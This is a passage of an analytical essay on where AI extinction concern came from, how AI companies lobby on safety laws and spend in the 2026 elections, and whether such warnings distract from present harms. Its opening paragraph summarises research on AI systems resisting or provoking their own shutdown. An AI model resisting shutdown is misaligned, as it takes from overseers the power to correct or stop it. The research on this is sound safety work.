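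That research included the 2015 work of Nate Soares and colleagues on whether a machine would let people switch it off. If designers assign too low a value to being shut down, the machine will resist, and if they assign too high a value, it will try to provoke its overseers into shutting it down. Burden and colleagues explain that a machine made exactly indifferent to shutdown has an incentive to take large risks, because shutdown protects it from the consequences of a bad outcome. Donors paid for this work, which refined a worry about turning off the power that goes back to Turing's broadcast.

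### Oxford, and Musk's $10 million

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Campos and Schiff date its founding to 2003 and his book *Superintelligence* to 2013, but the institute gave its own starting date as 2005, and Oxford University Press published the book in 2014. The institute's first money came from a new school at Oxford endowed by James Martin, a former IBM employee who grew rich by writing and consulting about computing. His fortune came from the technology business, but not from building AI, and his school supported research on many subjects, including ageing and migration.

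*Superintelligence* brought the paperclip machine and related arguments to a wide audience. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, and in January 2015 he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. That July the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams, mostly at universities. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Bostrom.

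The order of events is unusually clear here. A writer published a book of warning, the billionaire Elon Musk read it, and Musk's money reached the writer the following year. The gift could not have prompted the book, but it could easily have changed what happened next, because graduate students and professors could now apply for grants in a subject that had supported very few people. Musk was also already involved in AI. He had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and his car company, Tesla, was developing software to steer its cars.

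When industry first funded work on loss of control depends on what counts as industry money. If a fortune made elsewhere in technology counts, the date is 2005, already 40 years after Good's article. By about 2010 Thiel was both a donor to the institute and an investor in an AI company, and Tallinn soon was too. The companies were contributing their own researchers' time by 2016, when Google employees and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the Oxford institute worked with Google DeepMind on systems that people can interrupt.

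### How the worry helped to start the companies

The strongest objection to calling this an outsiders' concern is that some of the outsiders helped found the industry. According to TIME, Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010 to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg later led the company's work on AGI safety.

DeepMind's founders looked for money among people who already believed that AGI was possible. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*, and to Campos and Schiff. Business Insider reports that Thiel put in about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment. That was more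 than his foundation's recorded gifts to the institute over a decade.

Hassabis might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction, since he had prepared for a year to meet him and planned to win him over by talking about chess. The conference still mattered, because an institute that had come to fear AGI was running one of the few events where someone who wanted to build it could find an investor.

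In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds of investment and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a price that newspapers put at between $400 million and $650 million, so a 1% stake would have been worth $4 million to $6.5 million. That is more than Tallinn has given in his own name to MIRI, the institute that had warned him about AI, so he probably made more from DeepMind than he gave to MIRI.

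Worry about AI also helped to motivate OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk in an email that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two months later, Musk argued about the danger with Google co-founder Larry Page at a birthday party in California. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a *New York Times* article reprinted by ABS News Service, begins with that party and concludes that those who most feared AI decided to build it themselves. OpenAI opened in December, with Thiel among its backers.

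In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision to start openai". He may have been exaggerating, since he wrote this partly to tease Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop him, but the emails from 2015 also support the claim. The pattern repeated in 2021, when people who had left OpenAI over its direction founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round.

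Concern about AI risk predates DeepMind and OpenAI, and it helped each company find founders or money. This undermines the claim that the companies made up the danger to sell a product, but it also makes their later warnings harder to interpret. Founders who feared AI could sincerely conclude that "someone will build it, so it had better be us," and that conclusion also gave them an excellent reason to start a profitable company.

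The circle of people raising these concerns was also small. Timelines records that Dario Amodei was on the first call when Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed Yudkowsky's institute by telephone in 2011. Karnofsky later ran the field's largest funder, Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Amodei led it. None of them had an AI company to promote at the time of that call, but ten years later they could not be counted as three independent voices in favour of AI safety.

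### What the White House wrote in 2016

Kayser-Bril, who holds the deflection view, claims that documents such as one from the US government in 2016 and one from the European Commission in 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. This claim helps to test when the concern reached governments.

The best-known US government document on AI from 2016 is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House published that October. It does discuss the danger. The eighth page describes Good's intelligence explosion and a dystopian version in which people would no longer control their destiny "at best" and would be "extinct at worst". If this is the document Kayser-Bril had in mind, the claim is wrong as it stands.

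The document then said that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because a government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for some research on longer-term abilities. The document associated the scenario with science fiction and with recent statements by "some influential industry leaders". Kayser-Bril is therefore right about the priorities of 2016, but not about the document's contents.

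"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" gave as a reason for calm the consensus of private-sector experts, with which it agreed, that general AI was at least decades away. This counts against the view that the industry was promoting the fear. The report also mentioned a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, but it called such predictions highly uncertain.

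MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes some of the 161 public comments the White House had requested and received, selected from those that discussed safety and the long term. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could acquire a will of their own. Samuel had made the same argument in reply to Wiener 56 years earlier. AAAI said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery complained about celebrities who were not experts.

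The warnings came mainly from MIRI, Bostrom's institute and Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge. MIRI chose the excerpts, so they are not a fair sample of all 161 responses. Industry was not unanimous. A Boeing employee wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". OpenAI's Ian Goodfellow asked for public money to study how systems could learn what their users value, without mentioning extinction. But the main business lobby and the main scientific society both told the government not to worry, and it largely took their advice.

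Kayser-Bril has a better case in Europe. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt with matters such as manipulation, biometric surveillance and the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing. Official interest in the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human aims was slight before 2023, but the British government wrote in its *National AI Strategy* in September 2021 that it took this risk seriously.

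### Hinton and Bengio as witnesses

Defenders often point to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Both began to warn publicly about loss of control in 2023, too late for their warnings to show where the concern came from, but the warnings do bear on whether well-informed people hold the view without being paid to.

Hinton had worked for Google since 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. When he left, he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so, and that part of him regretted his life's work. He was 75 and already rich, so he gave up less by leaving than a young researcher with unsold shares would. A stronger reason to believe him than his departure is that he was revising his own judgement in a way that reflected badly on his achievements.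 He also said that Google had behaved very responsibly, so he had not simply fallen out with his employer.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had closer ties to the donors than his admirers usually mention. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave his research institute $2.4 million for work on AI safety, including $1.6 million for him and his colleagues at the university. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that designs safer AI systems, with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

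Only the first grant could have influenced Bengio's change of mind, because his later funding came after he announced his new view in 2023. The six-year gap between that grant and the change makes it less likely that the money bought his opinion. Bengio says he had not taken the danger seriously enough until he saw what ChatGPT could do. The grant may still have made him readier to change by bringing students who cared about the subject into his institute. The later funding does give him a reason not to abandon his view.

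LeCun saw the same progress as Hinton and Bengio and was not alarmed. He worked for Meta at the time, but his employer is a poor explanation of his opinion, because he had been dismissing fears of a machine takeover for years and continued to do so after he left. His case fits the idea that scientists are more willing to warn when they are freer, but three people are too few to show a pattern. Hinton and Bengio had also worked in the same small field for decades and were reacting to the same models, so the second change of mind adds less evidence than the first.

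The cases of Hinton and Bengio are most useful against the claim that only people paid by AI companies or safety donors believe in the danger. Hinton is a clear counterexample, since he gave his warning when he left a company and no critic has shown that a safety donor was paying him. Bengio is a weaker one, though he had worked on neural networks for some 30 years before any safety donor funded him.

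### Why priority in time does not explain 2023

The concern began outside the industry. Wiener, Good and others had set out the main parts of the argument before there were AI companies or safety donors to pay for it, and in 1960 the man who represented the computer industry thought the argument was nonsense. A critic could reply that the modern movement began with Yudkowsky and Bostrom and cites Wiener only for respectability. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both raised the danger by 2003, before Thiel, Tallinn, Musk or Open Philanthropy gave any money.

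Even if the concern arose outside the industry, that does not explain why it became prominent when it did. The argument had been available for decades and changed little between 2016, when the White House set it aside in a page, and 2023, when the president of the European Commission repeated it in a speech, so something else must have changed. By 2023, AI systems had become far more capable, donors had spent years placing people in think tanks and government offices, and the heads of AI companies had signed a statement on extinction. Because all of this happened within seven years, the timing alone does not show which of these changes made the concern prominent.

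In 2014 and 2015, a bestselling book warned about AI, and Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates supported the concern, much as famous signatories did in 2023. Officials noticed, but famous names were evidently not enough to persuade them while the most impressive AI could only play games and label photographs. But the donors' policy network also barely existed in 2016, so the comparison does not show that better technology would have been enough without that network.

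MIRI and Kayser-Bril agree that the discussion changed in 2023. MIRI attributes the change to the success of ChatGPT, while Kayser-Bril attributes it to executives who saw how useful the story of extinction could be. ChatGPT was an AI company's product, so on either account the industry did much to draw public attention to a warning it had not invented.

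## Do AI companies act as though the warnings serve them?

The deflection and capture views predict different conduct from AI companies. If warnings of extinction deflect attention, a company that issues them should oppose binding rules, especially rules on products it already sells. If the warnings are a means of capture, the company should support binding rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. A company that sincerely fears the technology should support at least some rules that would cost it money or delay its own products.

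When a leading AI company supports a strict rule on advanced models, it is hard to tell regulatory capture from sincere concern, because the rule burdens the leading companies as well as their rivals. It helps to know whom the rule exempts, whether the leading companies already comply, and whether an official could stop one of their own releases. The timing of the support also matters, because a company risks little by endorsing a bill that is bound to fail or praising one that the governor has already signed.

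A company may also say nothing about extinction and oppose regulation simply because regulation is expensive. If most of the industry behaves this way, most executives presumably do not think the warnings help them.

### Who warns and who reassures

By the end of 2024 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Elon Musk, who by then had his own AI company, xAI, had been saying so for a decade. He was the only sitting head of a very large technology company to call AI an existential risk outright.

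Most of the others played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", although his chief technology officer signed the extinction statement. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, since he told a television interviewer that humanity might lose control of the technology.

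Jensen Huang would have had a strong reason to spread fear of human extinction if that fear helped sell chips, but he compared AI to a microwave oven. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips used to train AI models, and its market value had by then risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought the warnings were bad for his business. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone them down, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

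Sam Altman's tone softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, eight years after his first stark warning, he said he did not think we were all going to go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only drawback he specified was disruption to the labour market. In May 2025, two years after he had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, since the models of those years mostly did what their users asked. But if the warnings were meant to attract customers and investors, he had good reason to keep repeating them during those years.

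Dario Amodei of Anthropic also published a long, hopeful essay in October 2024, partly to shed a reputation as a "doomer". In September 2025 he put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. A month later, under attack from David Sacks, he wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He became more insistent in 2026. In June he wrote that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, and in September he, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown.

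Amodei published his June essay before the break-in at Hugging Face, and Altman returned to the subject after it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic was locking in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Warnings are not free publicity for a company that expects each one to bring accusations of bad faith.

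### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act was the first large test of whether the companies' actions matched their statements. The Act puts heavy duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. In 2022 European legislators were considering whether to add general-purpose systems to that class. That September, OpenAI sent officials a paper, which TIME obtained the following year, arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose systems. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not class all such systems as high-risk.

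The episode that best fits the deflection view took place in May 2023. On 16 May, Altman asked the Senate for an AI licensing agency. On 24 May, he said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, a threat he dropped within two days. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May with his signature.

That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on general-purpose models, and the French start-up Mistral lobbied against them too. A European researcher interviewed for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* described industry attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold at which a model would count as advanced. According to the capture view, newcomers would ask for such changes and the leading companies would defend the strict version, but the leaders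 had spent the previous year trying to loosen it.

The companies' positions diverged further in 2025, when the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, as one would expect of a company that accepts rules about future catastrophes but resists rules about its present business.

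### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, was the first serious attempt in the United States to make safety precautions compulsory. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. Small developers were exempt. Makers of open models feared they would be liable for what other people did with the weights they released.

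OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, even though it came close to rules that would hurt their open-model competitors and spare them. Meta opposed it too. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate advanced AI instead. In 2023, when no bill was under consideration, OpenAI had asked for stricter regulation than this.

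In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it to remove the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new agency. Wiener accepted much of this. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. This is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's record, but Anthropic still negotiated a milder rule for itself when it could have accepted a stricter one.

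Musk said California should probably pass the bill, even though it would have covered xAI and could have raised the company's costs. However, he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a law that slowed it down. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it on 29 September.

California's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and may not punish whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and had asked Newsom the month before to treat companies as compliant if they met European or federal standards instead. Since the leading companies already published safety plans, the law required little new of Anthropic and did little to exclude other companies. Anthropic's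 endorsement is therefore weak evidence of whether it was acting sincerely or out of self-interest.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. While it was before the legislature, Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that it was too broad and might burden smaller companies. A company that wanted regulation to burden smaller companies would be unlikely to raise that objection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

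*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since cited its work with legislators in both states as evidence that it supports safety rules. Meanwhile, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was spending millions of dollars to keep one of the RAISE Act's authors out of Congress.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

Munis' article covered two Illinois bills. OpenAI backed one, SB 3444, which would shield developers of advanced models from liability if a model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people or over $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if AI helped someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), developers would be protected if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. They would also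 have to publish a safety plan, but the bill provided no way to enforce this. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

This is the clearest case of a company warning of catastrophe while trying to avoid liability for one. It does not suggest that OpenAI thinks the danger is imaginary, because a company that was sure its models could never kill a hundred people would gain nothing from the liability shield. OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

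Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. That bill would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and would make them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. The deflection view predicts that a company warning of extinction will resist this kind of rule, because it addresses present harms from products like the chatbot Anthropic sells.

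### Federal law and the power to stop a release

Many AI companies would prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That spring Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Amodei argued against the proposal in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

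In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) said that Congress should override state law only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and then only on the matters that regime covers. It also said that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI had supported nearly the opposite in Illinois two months earlier.

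The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An outside evaluator would then publish a review of each developer's own risk assessment. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected a violation and, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

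OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that Anthropic's plan would let the government block a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not. The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it releases models every few months, so a ban on releases would hurt it as much as anyone.

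The commitment is limited, however, because the framework offers the blocking power as one of several options and says legislators could start with something lighter. Axios noted that the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, so Anthropic could propose them with little risk of soon having to follow them.

Parts of the framework would also suit Anthropic commercially. The thresholds would spare start-ups but could catch a mid-sized rival, and makers of open models could hardly obey an order to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Both would mainly hurt Chinese developers, whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. There are national security reasons for these two measures, but critics looking for a policy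 that Anthropic supports, that costs it almost nothing and that weakens its rivals would find a better example here than in any of the state laws.

### What lobbyists ask for

Companies' public positions leave out much of what they do, since an executive can praise a bill while a trade association works to weaken it. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues tried to learn what companies do beyond those positions through 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody then affiliated with a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

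Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in 9. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than excessive ones. Most also thought industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The sample is small, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The study also predates most of the fights over American state laws. Wei and colleagues use "capture" more broadly than Andreessen does, to mean any policy that industry influence turns against the public interest. A company that lobbies against any regulation can therefore be guilty of it. The deflection and capture views are compatible under that definition, but readers can't tell from an accusation of capture which rules a company wants.

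The finding on agenda-setting would support the deflection view if companies were putting extinction on the agenda. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and examined how they were justified. Companies and governments mostly defended weak rules with arguments that industries have long used, most often that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. The result is more persuasive because Birhane's laboratory in Dublin works on AI accountability and has no wish to excuse the companies.

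The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These two companies talk most about extinction, but they spent far less than Meta, which dismisses that risk. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, about ten times as much as the two together, though on many subjects besides AI.

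### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors spent far more on the 2026 congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* reported in February 2026 that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year.

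The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs. Anthropic bans the use of its gifts in elections, but this restricts less than it appears to, because its money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning. By the end of June the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only a quarter of that had come from Anthropic.

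When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it denied acting for its own benefit, arguing that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The gifts are a poor test of that claim because the company could afford them whether its motive was conscience or favourable rules. Forty million dollars is less than 0.003% of Anthropic's value when it listed in November.

The two networks opposed each other in a New York Democratic congressional primary, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to calculate that the race took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. The $21.3 million is lower than the sum of the two figures above, probably because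 it comes from different records. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's victory did not keep the issue out of Congress.

After that, the networks became cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The advertising was not about AI's promise. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat for fighting the MAGA movement and another that praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

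*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that safety groups and individuals had also given directly, spending $48 million on candidates during the election cycle. The donors included a researcher at OpenAI. Brockman had by then withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

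The results proved him right. Gage (2026) found in *The AI Factions* that Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races it chose, including a Senate seat in South Carolina. Democrats backed by Public First did well, but the Republicans it backed mostly lost. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $250 million between them, and that in the races where the money could have made a difference, most of it went to support losing candidates.

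By Gage's totals, AI super PACs that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million and those that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, contrary to the usual picture of a rich industry outspending a few campaigners. The $44.4 million overstates what the safety movement spent, because it includes groups funded by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors who worry more about who controls AI than about extinction. The $27.9 million is less than a quarter of what the Leading the Future network had planned to spend, and the network finished with over $20 million in the bank.

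The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes both networks in its count of over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the election. It describes all of this as spending by a small group of very rich people to buy influence over how government regulates them. As an objection to the campaign finance system, this applies equally to both networks, but the combined total hides that the donors were paying for opposite policies.

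The election result is weak evidence of whether voters accepted the warnings. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. The donors' spending is better evidence of what they wanted. Brockman and the investors in Leading the Future paid to defeat a legislator who had turned the warnings into law, which they had no reason to do if they thought such laws would protect them.

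### How the predictions fare

The companies' records differ too much to support a single verdict on the industry.

| Company | Do its leaders warn of extinction? | Conduct on binding rules | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Leaned towards SB 1047 after amendments; endorsed SB 53; opposed the liability shield; would let government block releases | Sincere concern, with some commercial advantages |
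| OpenAI | Yes, though less in 2024 and 2025 | Lobbied to loosen the EU Act; opposed SB 1047; backed the liability shield | Deflection |
| xAI | Yes | Musk backed SB 1047; signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Sincere concern, or rivalry with OpenAI |
| Google | DeepMind's head does; Pichai has mentioned loss of control | Opposed SB 1047; signed the EU code | Ordinary resistance to regulation |
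| Meta | No | Opposed SB 1047; refused the EU code | Ordinary resistance to regulation |

The deflection view describes OpenAI's conduct from 2022 to the spring of 2026 fairly well. It fits less well with the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026, which would restrain OpenAI before most of its rivals, but so far those limits are only a proposal. The view does not fit Anthropic, which has supported liability for harm its products do to children, and it does not apply to Meta, which gives no warnings that could distract anyone.

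The capture theory is weakest as an explanation of the industry as a whole. Its central prediction is that the leading companies will support strict rules on advanced models, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed such a rule when California proposed one. The theory remains a partial explanation of Anthropic's behavior, mainly because of export controls and the difficulty open developers would have withdrawing a model.

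Of the AI companies, Anthropic has acted most like one sincerely concerned about the risks, but it has so far given up little by doing so. The laws it has endorsed mostly require what it already did, and the powers that would significantly constrain it exist only in its own framework. A much better test would be whether it supports a bill that has a real chance of passing and would let an agency stop its next release.

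Even a single company may be too divided to treat as one actor. OpenAI's chief executive has warned of extinction but has also called government approval of releases disastrous. Its president helped fund the campaign against a politician who wrote a safety law, and staff rebelled against that funding. At least one OpenAI researcher was giving his own money to candidates on the other side.

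## Have extinction warnings drawn attention away from present harms?

OpenAI's conduct fits the deflection view fairly well, but a company that wants a distraction may not get one. The distraction claim is that people would have given present harms more concern, money or legal attention if they had heard less about extinction. Researchers can test this claim without knowing anyone's motives because it concerns results.

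Counting articles or laws before and after the extinction warnings can't by itself show whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms. A parliament that passed ten laws on deepfakes in a year of constant talk about extinction might have passed fifteen without it. The effect may also differ between groups. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited sitting days and a foundation has a limited budget. Distraction is therefore more likely among legislators and funders than among the public, but the only experiments concern the public.

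### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from opinion pieces, interviews and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, in which they advocate self-regulation.
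- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their bills on future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that extinction warnings caused any of the four effects attributed to them. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry about extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, even though they played down the risks. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies still have to answer for present harms. In California, Governor Newsom signed several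 bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

The California example is the most persuasive of these, since legislators there had both kinds of bill before them in the same year. The Gemini example is weak because a company that reacts to an embarrassing scandal may still steer policy discussions towards the distant future.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that these effects amount to distraction. All four effects could be real without taking anything from present harms, unless the two subjects compete for the same limited attention. Extinction warnings might instead displace news unrelated to AI, or make people more curious about AI's faults in general. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. But they consider the claim of distraction largely unsupported.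 One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

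Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

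The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
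| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm rose when participants read extinction headlines, though only one increase was statistically significant. If the headlines had distracted readers from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read.

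The exception is the second study's fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it, and its figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. But chance does not easily explain the gap between the two results, and differences between the studies might matter. The second study, unlike the third, included Britons, and it asked each person about one harm of each kind, while the third asked about all of them. A small effect on how serious present harms seem therefore remains possible.

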